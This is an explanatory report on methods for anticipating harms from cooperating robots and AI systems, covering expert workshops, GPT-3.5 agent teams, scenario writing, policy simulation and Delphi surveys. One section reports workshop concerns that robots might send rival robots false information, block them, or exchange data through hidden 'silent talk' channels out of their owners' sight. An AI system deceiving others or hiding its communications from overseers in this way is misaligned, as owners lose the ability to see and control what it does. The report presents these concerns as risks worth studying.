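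The evidence for these factors varies. For network effects, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles. It answered about 96% of factual questions correctly from the original articles, but under 60% after eight rewrites. Robots that relay observations in their own words might lose details in the same way, although short factual messages would probably lose less than articles rewritten as jokes.

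The missile case is weaker evidence about robot teams because the failure Hammond and colleagues describe involved one automated system and its human operators. They use the case to illustrate the danger of automated commitments that nobody revokes in time. The operators had one minute to override the system but trusted its judgment, and both people on the aircraft died.

Emergent agency is the most speculative factor. The termite-inspired robots show that a group can do what its members cannot, but they did no harm. Hammond and colleagues knew of no case in which a group of advanced AI agents had acquired a goal or capability of its own. Broken glass and faulty maps are more urgent concerns for someone assessing household robots.

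### Two workshops on a household

Rousi and colleagues tried to anticipate team harms in the household with two vacuum cleaners and a robot arm. Their earlier report describes two workshops, one held over two days in February 2023 and the other online that June. Eight researchers took part in each, and five attended both, for a total of 11 people. All 11 had doctorates, in fields ranging from robotics and software engineering to cognitive science and social ethics. At each workshop, participants spent 30 minutes noting concerns alone and then compared them as a group.

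The researchers sorted the 61 mentions of a concern from the February workshop into 13 themes. Communication accounted for 17 mentions (27.9%) and cooperation for 10 (16.4%). User experience came next with 6, followed by human oversight and trustworthiness with 5 each. Data security and privacy had only 3.

Many of the concerns about communication and cooperation came from rivalry between manufacturers. A company might program its robots to share useful information with machines of the same brand but withhold it from a competitor's, or to send the competitor's robots false information. It might also program them to block the path of a competitor's robots. In this household, the vacuum cleaners could keep the arm away from a spill, and the owners might well blame the arm.

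The participants also worried about exchanges hidden from the owners. People would talk to the robots in ordinary language, while the robots communicated with each other through a separate channel, which Rousi and colleagues call "silent talk". The robots could then collect and share data about the household without the owners' knowledge, even if the owners read every conversation they could see.

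These findings are useful because they describe who might do what to whom, and a review of a single robot would probably miss them. But the workshops involved no working robots, so they provide no evidence that any manufacturer would behave this way.

For the June workshop, the researchers put more emphasis on generative AI and asked participants to work through a grid of technical layers. Diversity now came up most often, with 8 mentions (10%), mostly about whether disabled people and speakers of different languages could use the robots. Communication fell to 6 mentions (7.5%). Participants also raised planned obsolescence, where a manufacturer designs a product to need replacing early. The household had not changed, so the change in ranking probably reflects the grid and the new emphasis. The number of mentions is therefore a poor guide to which harms are most likely or most serious, and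 Rousi and colleagues warn against generalising from such a small sample.

### Two teams of GPT-3.5 agents

Rousi and colleagues then ran a third workshop without human participants. They set up two teams of three agents, all based on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. The agents took turns responding to the previous contribution, adding ideas and criticising them. One team discussed for 5 rounds and the other for 15. Another GPT-3.5 agent judged which team would make the better AI ethics analysts.

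The teams produced 103 ideas, most of them familiar from published guidelines. Both teams discussed privacy, bias, and accountability and transparency, and both listed "ethical considerations", which merely repeated the task. Many of their ideas were remedies, such as audits and public education, although the researchers had asked for concerns. The team with 15 rounds covered more topics, including job losses, environmental damage and the power of robots over people.

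The judge preferred the team that had talked for longer, but this is weak evidence of quality because the judge appears to have favored breadth. When the researchers gave one team a narrower project description, the judge always chose the other team for being more comprehensive. For someone assessing a particular home, a precise concern about the arm and the vacuum cleaners is more useful than another general remark about accountability.

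### Comparing the people with GPT-3.5

Rousi and colleagues conclude that the human experts put more emphasis on new concerns, while the GPT agents mostly repeated existing guidelines. The lists do differ in this way, but the study cannot show whether being human or GPT caused the difference, because the two groups worked from different material. The people considered a household with three specific robots, while the GPT teams had the general project description "build a team of large language model agents cooperating", which does not mention a home, a vacuum cleaner or a rival manufacturer. People given only that description might also have listed familiar concerns such as privacy and bias.

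The human participants had other advantages. They belonged to the research team, had helped choose the scenario and had worked on the subject for over a year. They also met in person for two days, so one person's idea could prompt another's. An ordinary design team might do much worse than this well-prepared group of specialists. Because the researchers studied their own discussions, their expectations may also have influenced how they sorted the concerns into themes.

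The abstract also overstates the contrast. It lists data privacy and bias among the themes the humans emphasised more, but privacy made up under 5% of mentions at the February workshop, while privacy and bias were central for both GPT teams. The humans differed more from the GPT teams in their attention to deceit and commercial rivalry.

The people also missed something. One GPT-3.5 team raised dependence on technology, which Rousi and colleagues say their own team had not mentioned. In this household, a resident could forget how to manage when the arm breaks down. Rao and colleagues found in their study of model cards that developers often overlook the same kind of harm. GPT-3.5's idea was not new, but the experts had not thought of it, so an ordinary list of harms is worth consulting even after a productive workshop.

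Neither the people nor the GPT teams directly raised deepfakes. Rousi and colleagues noticed the omission afterwards and gave the example of a household robot that takes on the likeness of a neighbour, who might never have agreed to it and might find it humiliating. Combining the two sets of ideas would still have missed this harm, which fits the scenario well.

The GPT-3.5 result is now mainly of historical interest. Current models are far more capable, and the result gives no basis for estimating what they would find. A fair comparison would give people and a current model the same household, instructions and working time. Judges would then rate each concern without knowing whether a person or a model suggested it.

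### The MORUL model

Rousi and colleagues used the workshops to develop MORUL, a model for the ethical development of cooperating robots. It divides a multi-robot system into layers so that developers can work out where a problem might arise. The grid at the June workshop was an early version, with six layers and three kinds of concern: safety, security and effects on society. The table below explains each layer and gives a concern that participants connected with it.

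| Layer | What it covers | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Human interaction | How people instruct the robots and receive answers | A disabled resident may be unable to use the system |
| Behavioural hardware | The parts that move and act | Robots with different hardware may not work well together |
| Sensorial hardware | Cameras and other sensors | The manufacturer may collect data for its own purposes |
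| Deliberation, or "robot brain" | The processor that chooses what to do | The manufacturer's commercial goals may override the owner's wishes |
| Communication and networking | Exchanges between robots | People may lose track of what the robots are doing |
| System of systems | The wider network of connected systems | Built-in rules may differ between languages and technical standards |

The later version places these layers within broader domains. The corporate domain covers business strategy and values, which affect whether one company's robots will cooperate with another's. The societal domain covers laws, standards and other forms of governance. A third domain covers the systems and artefacts. Culture is part of the whole model because it influences how people design and use robots.

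A developer could use the model to trace one concern through several parts of the system. For example, if the vacuum cleaners do not share a map with the arm, the problem appears in the communication layer. Its cause may be a business decision in the corporate domain, and a standard requiring manufacturers to share maps would belong to the societal domain. Rewriting the robots' messages would achieve little if the manufacturer still wanted to exclude its rival.

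MORUL is also meant to show when to look for problems, since Rousi and colleagues do not expect developers to find every ethical issue before production. They recommend adding "pit-stops", when the robots pause so that people can check what the robots have learned. These pauses would be particularly useful for robots that adapt to each other, because a review before installation covers only their initial behaviour.

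MORUL has an advantage over lists written for one system at a time because it includes a layer for communication between robots, which an assessor working through the model has to consider. However, like a broad risk category, the layer does not suggest what might go wrong in that communication. The concerns in MORUL came from the same workshops that produced the model, so the good fit between them does not prove that the model helps other people find new concerns. In their earlier report, Rousi and colleagues planned to apply the model to working prototypes.

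### How people judge a robot team

Owners might notice some team harms themselves, but their impressions of a robot team can be misleading. In *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (Miyauchi, Groß and Chen, 2026), 90 people watched simulated teams of ten small robots that had to find a hidden target area and all gather there as quickly as possible. The researchers varied the robots' speed, the distance between them, and how long each robot shared the target's location before heading there itself. Each observer rated 15 teams for warmth, competence and how much they would like the team as a partner.

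Observers rated robots as warmer when the robots spent longer sharing the location, and as more competent when the robots kept further apart. Speed made no significant difference to either rating. These ratings predicted which teams people preferred far better than the time the team took did. On a standardised scale, the effects were 0.92 for competence, 0.74 for warmth and 0.12 for actual performance.

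This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The same person gave all three ratings in a row, so someone who liked a team may have rated it highly on everything, whereas completion time was measured independently. Still, observers described robots as helping others when the robots were following a setting that made them share information for longer. A manufacturer could choose such settings to make a team seem considerate without making it any safer.

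In a second study, 16 people each controlled one robot in a team. They gave lower ratings than observers had to the teams observers found warmest and most competent, and higher ratings to the teams observers had rated lowest. Miyauchi and colleagues attribute this difference to taking part. But they had selected the teams partly for their extreme ratings, and extreme ratings tend to move towards the average when new people rate the same teams.

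Rousi and colleagues also found that their GPT-3.5 agents routinely thanked and praised each other before offering criticism. They warned that robots that talk this way could seem to care about people while serving someone else's interests. A hospital that asks patients whether they like its delivery robots should therefore also count how often the robots block patients' way.

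## Writing scenarios of future use

A scenario is a short, concrete story about a possible future use of a technology. The writer invents particular people, gives them the system and works out what happens next. This detail helps because a broad category such as "communication between robots" leaves the assessor to imagine what could go wrong. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) traces the method back to the 1950s and describes its early use in military planning, public policy and business strategy.

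### From a product to a set of stories

The writer first fixes the technology, the setting and the time horizon. Two robot vacuum cleaners and a robot arm in one family's kitchen, two years after purchase, are specific enough to write about, whereas "household robots" is too vague. *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination* (2023), an account of ethics workshops at Google, describes scenarios that extend a team's own technology five or ten years ahead. With a shorter horizon, the writer can rely more on products that firms are already developing. Brey gives the example of household robots that several firms are designing to collect and store personal information. An assessor can say with some confidence that such robots will reach the market and bring new privacy risks, but not whether conscious robots will exist in thirty years.

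The next step is to identify the uncertainties. The TechEthos project collected trends under six headings (social, technological, economic, ecological, political and legal, and human values) and considered their effects over the short, medium and long term. A search like this produces far more than a story can include, and the uncertainties worth keeping are those that would change what happens to people. In the kitchen example, one is whether the two manufacturers let their machines share information, and another is whether the robots follow a fixed timetable or wait for instructions. Combining the two possible answers to each question gives four stories.

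Each story has to be internally consistent. If the manufacturers share nothing at the start, the arm cannot use the vacuum cleaners' timetable later. Writing several stories makes it harder to mistake any one of them for a forecast.

The assessor then reads the stories for harms and for moments when a designer, an owner or a regulator could have changed the outcome. The last step is to revise the design or policy and write the story again, because a remedy can cause new problems.

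According to Brey, an assessor can write scenarios first and then look for ethical issues in them, or start from a value such as privacy and explore only scenarios that involve it. He suggests that the second approach may be more effective. But it has the same main weakness as lists, because a writer who starts from privacy will mostly find harms to privacy. For a novel deployment, it makes sense to write at least some scenarios before choosing the values.

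### Predictive, explorative and normative scenarios

In 2006, Lena Börjeson and colleagues proposed a widely used classification of scenarios, based on the question the writer wants to answer. FoAM's wiki page *scenario methods* lists its three types and the two subtypes of each. The household examples are hypothetical.

| Type | Question | Subtypes | Household example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | What will happen? | Forecasts; what-if scenarios | How many hours a day will the robots run next year, and how many if electricity prices double? |
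| Explorative | What can happen? | External scenarios, about events outside the user's control; strategic scenarios, about the user's own choices | What could family life be like if the two manufacturers merge, or if the owners let the robots set the timetable? |
| Normative | How can we reach a specific target? | Preserving scenarios, which keep the present system; transforming scenarios, which change it | How could the family keep its evenings together, with these robots or with a different way of sharing chores? |

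Explorative scenarios are the most useful for finding unfamiliar harms because the writer can consider an event without first showing that it is likely. Predictive scenarios need data about similar systems, which a novel deployment lacks. Normative scenarios are more helpful once someone has identified a harm. The writer can then describe a future without it and work backwards to the decisions that would lead there, a technique called backcasting.

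### A dinner with three robots

The following explorative scenario is about an invented family. In this version, the manufacturers share information and the robots follow a timetable. The sentence in italics describes the harm.

> Two years ago the Lindqvists added a robot arm to their kitchen. The vacuum cleaners start there at half past six, when electricity gets cheaper, and send the arm their starting time. The arm has learned that people leave the table once their plates are gone, so it takes each plate as soon as somebody puts down a fork. The parents like having a clean kitchen by seven. Dinner now lasts fifteen minutes instead of forty. Maja, who is thirteen, no longer tells her parents about school, and her father thinks this is because of her age.

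A list of principles would probably not have revealed this harm. No data has leaked, nobody is hurt, and the owners can look up the timetable. An assessor could classify the lost conversations under "autonomy" or "solidarity" afterwards, but neither word would prompt an assessor to time a family's dinner. A review of the arm alone might also miss the problem, because the hurry comes from the vacuum cleaners' timetable. The experts who discussed a similar household in workshops worried that manufacturers would refuse to cooperate, but this harm depends on manufacturers cooperating.

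The manufacturer could change the rule for clearing plates so that the arm never touches the table while anyone is sitting there. In the rewritten story, Maja's grandfather eats slowly and the vacuum cleaners wait. Every evening the parents get a phone message saying that cleaning is late because the table is in use, and soon the family starts hurrying him. A better remedy might be to start cleaning when the kitchen is empty and send no message.

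An invented example can show what kind of harm a story may reveal, but not how often writers find harms that later occur. Its detail is also a weakness, because every event a writer adds makes the complete story less probable. Suppose the manufacturers share information, the arm learns to clear early, the family leaves the table sooner, and Maja stops talking about school. If each step has a 70% chance given the earlier ones, the probability of all four is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. The general claim that the robots might shorten family meals is at least as probable as the full story, because it is true whenever the story is true and in many other cases.

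The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people sometimes rate a detailed description as more probable than a more general one that includes it, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. A company that reads about Maja may therefore spend its budget on dinner times and neglect a duller but more likely problem.

Assessors do best to use a scenario's details to find the harm, then set them aside when judging the risk. In this case, the claim to assess is that early clearing hurries people away from meals, and the child's name and what she has stopped talking about don't affect it. Assessors can estimate how likely such hurrying is, and some forms of hazard analysis turn scenarios into probabilities.

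Many scenario writers judge scenarios by plausibility instead of probability. Urueña (2019), in *Understanding "plausibility"*, notes that plausibility is treated as a necessary test although there is no agreement on what it means or how to apply it. Brey considers a future plausible if its likelihood is not negligible, so his test still involves a rough estimate of probability. Someone who only means that a story is coherent could accept a much less likely future.

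### Stories in which moral views change

Scenarios often change the technology but leave people's values as they are, as if technology could not influence moral beliefs. 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, lists this as one of three common faults in scenarios. The second is that they treat moral and social questions haphazardly, because they usually rely on technologists' assessments. The third is that they depict a future in which nobody disagrees.

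Boenink, Swierstra and Stemerding (2010), in *Anticipating the Interaction between Technology and Morality*, developed techno-moral scenarios to address these faults. The scenarios describe how technology and moral views change each other. They focus on "soft impacts", such as changes in social roles, norms or people's sense of who they are, rather than the quantifiable effects that most other tools cover.

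Arnaldi (2018), in *Retooling Techno-Moral Scenarios*, describes the method in three steps, which the example of a dinner guest can illustrate.

1. The writers describe the moral landscape: what the technology may be able to do, what people currently believe about it, and how similar disputes went in the past. For example, hosts today rarely ask guests whether they mind a robot's camera. Earlier arguments about phones at the table or cameras in shops may be useful precedents.
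2. They imagine a controversy by setting the promises made for the technology against the likely objections. A guest asks the Lindqvists to switch off the arm during dinner. The hosts reply that it only looks at plates and that everyone gets used to such things.
3. They weigh the arguments and choose one or more plausible ways for the dispute to end. In one future, switching off the robots for guests becomes ordinary politeness. In another, people regard a guest who asks for this as rude.

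Writers can repeat the second and third steps to reach further into the future, with each settlement as the starting point for the next dispute. They can draw some of the arguments from past debates. *Exploring techno-moral change* (2009), an earlier paper by Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink, uses recurring patterns in debates about new technology, such as the argument that "everyone gets used to it", as a kind of grammar for future controversies.

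In the future where the guest seems rude, a survey taken then might miss a harm. Few people would complain about the cameras, because objecting would no longer be respectable. An assessor who assumes that today's values will last might expect complaints to continue, and take their absence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

This leaves open whose standard to use. Guests in that future may sincerely not mind the cameras, and it is debatable whether they have lost anything. Techno-moral scenarios do not settle this question, because they only describe how moral views might change. People have to judge separately whether the change would be good.

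Arnaldi also asks who would be responsible. If the arm drops a hot pan on a guest, society might punish whoever was at fault, or compensate the guest through insurance without looking for a culprit. It might restrict such arms as a precaution, or bring manufacturers, owners and the public together to steer their design. Arnaldi proposes writing a rough scenario for each of these four approaches and then combining parts of them. He also wants members of the public to help write such scenarios, which researchers had mostly written themselves.

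Techno-moral scenarios often look far ahead, which exposes them to an objection that the philosopher Alfred Nordmann made in *If and Then* (2007). An ethicist begins with a conditional claim, for example that if robots come to run family life, children will need a right to overrule them. Soon people are debating that right as though robots already ran family life, without any new evidence that they will, and the debate takes up attention that existing problems need.

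Nordmann raises a related difficulty in *(Im)Plausibility2*, whose title stands for "plausibility squared". Readers judge whether an event is plausible in a scenario's imagined world, but that world is itself only more or less plausible. It is quite believable that a guest would object to the arm in the Lindqvists' kitchen, but that is no evidence that many families will have such a kitchen.

Arnaldi accepts that speculation is a danger and proposes tying the scenarios to history. He says writers should refer constantly to past controversies and familiar arguments, which limits what they can invent. This makes the "then" part of an "if and then" argument more credible but does little to support the "if" part, because the history of arguments about phones cannot show that robot arms will become common.

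Another reply is that the objection rests on a misunderstanding of what scenarios are for. *Encountering future uncertainties through scenario technology* presents them as a way to unsettle people's expectations and make them rely less on existing knowledge, rather than as predictions. This is a good answer to the complaint that a scenario did not come true, but a less convincing one to Nordmann's worry about attention, since discussing an unlikely future still takes up meeting time.

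The objection is weakest when the "if" assumes little. A manufacturer about to sell the arm does not have to speculate about whether it will exist. For stories set further in the future, writers can state the premise and the evidence for it at the top of each story, so readers can discard the story if the premise turns out to be false.

### Who writes the stories and who judges them

Scenarios have become much more common in computing research. In their 2025 review, Barnett and colleagues searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery for papers published between January 2015 and January 2025. They screened 555 records and kept 59. Many of the excluded papers used "scenario" to mean something else, such as a set of test conditions for a self-driving car. The number of relevant papers rose from about two a year between 2015 and 2020 to 15 in 2024.

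AI was the main subject of 21 of the 59 papers (36%), and all but one of those dated from 2022 or later. The reviewers sorted the 59 papers by their main purpose:

| Purpose | Papers |
|---|---|
| Gather the needs and values of the people concerned | 22 (37%) |
| Help marginalised groups imagine technological futures | 12 (20%) |
| Provoke ethical reflection and critical awareness | 10 (17%) |
| Anticipate threats and risks | 10 (17%) |
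| Explore perceptions and effects of novel technologies | 5 (8%) |

Only about one paper in six used scenarios mainly to look for harms. One of these papers built scenarios into a role-playing game in which software developers identified security threats. In another, about AI, a participant said that clients hated how abstract AI ethics tools were and would love something this specific.

These papers mostly evaluated scenarios by asking people what they thought of them. In 21 papers, participants only gave feedback, such as ratings or choices between fixed options, and experts alone had written the scenarios in 19 of those. In 13 papers, participants could also change what the researchers had written, in 17 they helped to create the scenarios, and in five they controlled the whole process. In the remaining three, the researchers wrote and judged the scenarios by themselves. Barnett and colleagues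 recorded who took part, but not whether any of the harms in the scenarios later occurred. Their review is good evidence that people can understand and discuss scenarios, but it provides no evidence that the scenarios identify the right harms.

Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration*, review more than 70 Google workshops held with engineering teams between 2019 and 2025. Each team discussed a techno-moral scenario about its own technology, which ended on a cliffhanger. The facilitators, most of whom had worked at Google, identified 24 ways such a workshop can fail. For example, engineers may see no connection with their work, or senior people may dominate the discussion. The teams volunteered and the facilitators used no formal outcome measures, so here too nobody can tell how many products changed as a result.

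The choice of writer matters because writers decide which futures appear. The foresight researcher Cynthia Selin, whom Barnett and colleagues quote, wrote in 2006 that scenarios are "always selective and political". The arm's manufacturer might write a story about the Lindqvists' kitchen that never mentions the cleaner who used to come on Fridays. Brey cites the ethicist Federica Lucivero's warning that scientists and engineers tend to present positive visions that help to sell their ideas.

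acatech's *Technology Futures*, a publication from Germany's national academy of science and engineering, agrees that no such vision is objective. It recommends that authors disclose the values, agendas and interests behind their work. Disclosure helps readers to discount a biased story, but does not supply the story that is missing. For that, someone else has to influence the choice. In the NanoFutures project on nanotechnology, which Selin (2014) describes in *Negotiating Plausibility*, researchers asked for the public's preferences among several futures and used them to refine the scenarios. Researchers can also collect scenarios from large groups of people, so that no single author chooses them all.

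### Rewriting a story under a new law

Scenarios can also help compare remedies. A writer describes a harm, rewrites the story as if a new rule were in force, and asks readers whether the second version is less bad. In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) tried this with GPT-4, using Article 50 of the EU's AI Act as the rule. Article 50 requires transparency about certain AI systems, including labels on some AI-generated content.

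The researchers began with a taxonomy of 50 effects that generative AI might have on news and information, such as job losses or polarisation. For each effect, GPT-4 wrote three short stories set in the United States in 2029. The researchers then gave it the text of Article 50, and it rewrote each story as though the law applied. Two of the researchers checked whether the stories showed the intended effect and dropped 11 of the 50 effects because too few of their stories did. This left 39 effects and 117 pairs of stories.

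The researchers recruited 234 people in the United States, and six of them read each pair. Half saw the original first and half saw the rewritten version first. They scored both versions from 1 to 5 on four questions.

| Rating | What readers judged | Original average | Change under the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | How bad the situation is | 3.66 | −0.38 |
| Plausibility | Whether it may reasonably happen | 3.94 | −0.03 |
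| Magnitude | How many people the harm could affect | 3.79 | −0.23 |
| Specificity to vulnerable groups | How far the harm falls on people at greater risk of poor health or social status | 3.06 | −0.13 |

Readers thought the law would help with some harms much more than others. Severity fell most for legal rights, by 0.89 points, but all the stories in that group were about copyright. It fell by 0.72 for effects on people's autonomy, 0.63 for effects on work and 0.56 for political effects. It did not change significantly for education, security or social cohesion. The average severity of "media fatigue" rose slightly, perhaps because labels give tired readers one more thing to think about.

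These scores depend heavily on how the law works in GPT-4's stories. In one original story, an AI system makes up a scandal and a politician drops out of an election. In the rewritten version, the article carries an "AI-generated" tag and news readers all pay attention to the fact-checking. Evaluators would naturally rate that ending as less severe. A policymaker needs to know whether real readers notice such tags, but GPT-4 wrote the story so that they do.

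GPT-4 also left out some harms. It could not produce suitable stories about discrimination, possibly because of safeguards against toxic content. When the researchers asked for physical harm, it wrote about anxiety. In an early test that gave it only the broad theme of "well-being", nine out of ten stories involved mental harm and none physical harm. The stories became more varied when the researchers gave the model each of the 50 effects by name. So a taxonomy that is too vague to reveal a harm by itself can still supply good subjects for stories.

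The readers also disagreed with one another. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, a later study by the same team (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026), reports an average agreement score of only 0.07 for these ratings, where 1 means perfect agreement. The small overall fall in severity is fairly reliable because it averages about 700 pairs of ratings, but the result for any single effect is much less so, with only three stories and six readers each.

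The 2026 study expanded the method from one law to combinations of measures that members of the public had suggested, such as having news publishers disclose any use of AI in their stories. There were 31 measures for political manipulation alone, which makes 2³¹, or just over two billion, possible combinations. No group of people could read that many rewritten stories, so Barnett and colleagues used another OpenAI model, o3-mini, to estimate the ratings. On a test set of 18 stories, its severity scores correlated at 0.79 with human readers' average scores.

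A genetic algorithm then searched for good combinations. It starts with random sets of measures, scores them, mixes parts of the better ones, makes occasional random changes and repeats the process. In simplified form, the score for each set was

F = αM − βC + γD

where M is the fall in perceived harm, C is the cost as judged by the research team, and D is how strongly the public supported the measures. The weights α, β and γ let policymakers decide how much each of these should count.

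The weights made a large difference. When only harm counted, the best sets contained 11 measures on average and lowered severity by 1.76 points. With equal weights, they usually contained one measure and still lowered it by 1.28 points. This may be because one well-chosen measure achieves most of the benefit, but a language model may also tend to write a happier ending when it has to rewrite a story to include any remedy. The study cannot separate these explanations.

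When cost was ignored, the measures selected in 67% of the runs included at least one that the researchers had judged unworkable, such as labelling every AI-generated post on social media. Barnett and colleagues stress that their scores measure perceived harm, not actual harm, and offer the method as a way to choose which policies to test properly. A simple improvement would be to write another version of each story in which the remedy is in force but people ignore it. The Lindqvists' manufacturer could do this for a setting that delays the arm until dinner is over, by describing a family that never finds the setting.

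## Asking experts and the people affected

A scenario can contain only what its writer thinks of, so assessors also consult other people. The harms they hear about depend on whom they ask. If a hospital plans to buy delivery robots, a robotics engineer might warn that the robots will lose their radio signal in the lift, while a night cleaner might point out that laundry trolleys fill the corridor the robots would use at five every morning.

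### How a Delphi study works

Experts who discuss a question in one room may defer to the most senior person or to the majority. The Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in a 1963 paper, makes this less likely by keeping the experts' answers anonymous.

1. The organisers send every expert the same questions. Each expert answers alone, usually with a rating, and can give reasons.
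2. The organisers send back the spread of ratings and the reasons, without names.
3. The experts answer again and either keep or change their ratings. The organisers may repeat the last two steps.

Suppose ten experts rate how serious it would be if robots used the hospital's lifts. Eight choose 2 out of 5 and two choose 5. One of the two explains that a single lift serves the operating theatres. In the next round, the others may raise their ratings after learning about the lift. But the two may also lower theirs simply because they were outnumbered, since anonymous results still show how many people disagreed. Agreement at the end is therefore weak evidence that the panel is right. For someone looking for new harms, the comment about the lift is more useful than the average rating.

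### A panel of 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the method to compare AI risks. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, each with at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive research contributions. The panel rated the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts (79%) completed all three.

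For each risk within their expertise, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that nobody would add safeguards against AI risks, and once assuming that organisations and governments would take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts also rated who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for addressing it. Every expert chose up to three of the 24 risks as their greatest concerns.

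| Place | Severity without new safeguards (average out of 5) | Greatest concerns (share of experts) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or hacking (3.49) | Weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) |
| 2 | Competitive dynamics, or a race between developers or states (3.49) | Power centralisation (23.5%) |
| 3 | Weapons and cyberattacks (3.49) | Disinformation and influence (22.1%) |
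| 4 | Power centralisation (3.47) | Loss of a shared view of reality (21.6%) |
| 5 | False information (3.44) | Dangerous capabilities (21.6%) |

The severity ranking means little, because the five averages lie within 0.05 points of each other. Without new safeguards, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic measures, the estimate still exceeded 10% for five risks. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions against combining these figures into one, because the categories overlap.

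These percentages are better evidence of how worried specialists are than of how often catastrophes will happen. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that subject experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Worried people may also be more willing to answer a survey about AI risk. Of the 826 experts whose invitations the team could track, 163 completed it.

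The main paper gives no overall measure of how far ratings moved between rounds, so it is hard to tell how much the experts learned from one another. Their comments show that some changed their ratings and others did not. After reading other people's reasons, one expert raised the vulnerability of education to multi-agent risks from "minimally" to "highly". Another read the comments on unreliable AI and kept the same view of who was most vulnerable. The survey pre-filled each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easier to keep a rating than to change it.

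The experts agreed most at the top of the scale. They reached consensus on 81% of the vulnerability ratings whose median was 5 ("extremely vulnerable"), but on only 14% of those whose median was 3. Part of this difference comes from the definition of consensus, which required at least 90% of ratings to lie within one point of the median and more than 60% to match it exactly. A median of 5 means that at least about half the experts chose 5, so the second condition is easier to meet than when the median is 3.

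### Where multi-agent risks ranked

Multi-agent risks ranked outside the top five for both severity and concern. A lack of expertise probably does not explain this, since 109 of the 272 experts said they knew the subject.

Overlap between the categories probably explains some of the result. One expert called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks" than a separate risk. Someone who fears that groups of agents will attack computer networks may reasonably choose "cyberattacks" as a main concern. Another expert asked who could audit 100 or 200 linked agents spread across three continents, and Saeri and colleagues list that comment under lack of transparency.

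The severity scale is also poorly suited to measuring the kind of harm that robot teams are likely to cause. It covers ten areas, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy, but omits psychological harm, which comes first in BSI's definition of ethical harm. A convoy of hospital robots that traps a patient on crutches would count as "negligible" under physical harm unless it caused more than minor injuries. Overreliance on AI, another harm that is hard to count in deaths or dollars, ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may care about things the scale does not capture, or may find risks outside their own field more alarming.

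*Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists which research on AI reliability and security was most promising, and multiplied their ratings of importance and tractability. Research on multi-agent interactions consistently ranked highly. This is compatible with the subject's low rank in the Delphi study, because research can be promising even if the problem it addresses is unlikely to kill a million people. The Delphi panel was comparing threats to whole societies, so a hospital buying a fleet of robots should not treat the low rank as reassurance.

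### Collecting harms from the public

The Delphi panel rated AI users and other affected people as the most vulnerable groups for nearly all the risks. But the panelists qualified through their professional work on AI risk, so they were mostly judging what would happen to others. Among those who gave a region, 79% came from North America or Europe and two people came from Africa. Such a panel may know a lot about language models but very little about how a family in Nairobi shares one phone, for example.

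Researchers who want to hear from the public usually follow four steps. A study of hospital robots might proceed like this:

1. The researchers describe the system in plain words: "Twelve robots will carry meals and medicine along the corridors, day and night."
2. They give people a prompt, such as "Describe a day on the ward when this goes badly", or a vignette, which is a short hypothetical situation.
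3. People write freely in reply, or rate harms that the researchers have listed.
4. The researchers code the written answers by giving each harm a label, so that they can group similar harms and compare groups of people.

Ratings are quick to compare, but they cover only the harms on the list. Open-ended answers can reveal harms nobody had listed, though researchers may miss these if they categorize the answers carelessly. For example, if a patient writes that she stopped walking to the window because of the robots, a researcher could label this "mobility" and miss that she met other patients there.

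Some researchers use surveys to have many members of the public write or respond to scenarios. A 2024 study by Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, included in a review by Barnett and colleagues, used scenarios to map how the public perceived AI chatbots. Surveys cost less per person than workshops and prevent confident participants from talking over others, but respondents cannot build on each other's ideas.

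A larger sample makes it more likely that somebody will mention an uncommon harm. If a share p of the population would name a harm, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen people names it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2% of people would name a harm, there is about a 15% chance that at least one person will name it in a group of eight, the size of each of the researchers' workshops on household robots. The chance rises to about 87% with 100 people and 95% with 150. But the formula assumes that the survey can reach people who would name the harm. If only wheelchair users would think of it and the survey reaches none of them, the chance is zero however many others answer. For a particular hospital, ten interviews with patients who have difficulty walking may therefore reveal more than a large national survey.

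### ECHO: starting from a bias

A vignette can also begin with a fault in the AI system. In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali present a method for linking AI biases to the harms that people expect from them, and apply it to disease diagnosis and hiring.

The researchers use five kinds of bias. Representation bias, for example, occurs when training data leaves out part of the population, and deployment bias occurs when people use a system in a context it was not designed for. The researchers first identify the people with a stake in the system, including "passive" stakeholders such as patients and job applicants, who do not build or run it. They then write vignettes that turn each bias into a concrete event. One might describe a diagnostic system that was trained mainly on younger patients' scans and misses a tumour in an 80-year-old woman.

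Human participants and a language model judge which harms could follow from each bias, using a published taxonomy whose five types include lost opportunities, poorer service for some groups and damage to relationships. The researchers enter the results in an ethical matrix, a table with a row for each kind of stakeholder and a column for each bias. The cells show the expected harms, so a developer worried about one bias can look down its column to see who might suffer and how.

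People associated the same bias with different harms in different contexts. This supports assessing a hospital and a recruitment agency separately, even if their systems share a technical fault. Tantalaki and colleagues also report statistical support for links between specific biases and the harms people expect from them, but even a widely expected harm may never occur.

Because the method starts from a bias, it is less useful for systems that work as their makers intended. In the Lindqvist scenario, the robot arm shortened the family's dinner without treating anyone unfairly or learning from poor data, so the matrix would have no obvious column for this effect.

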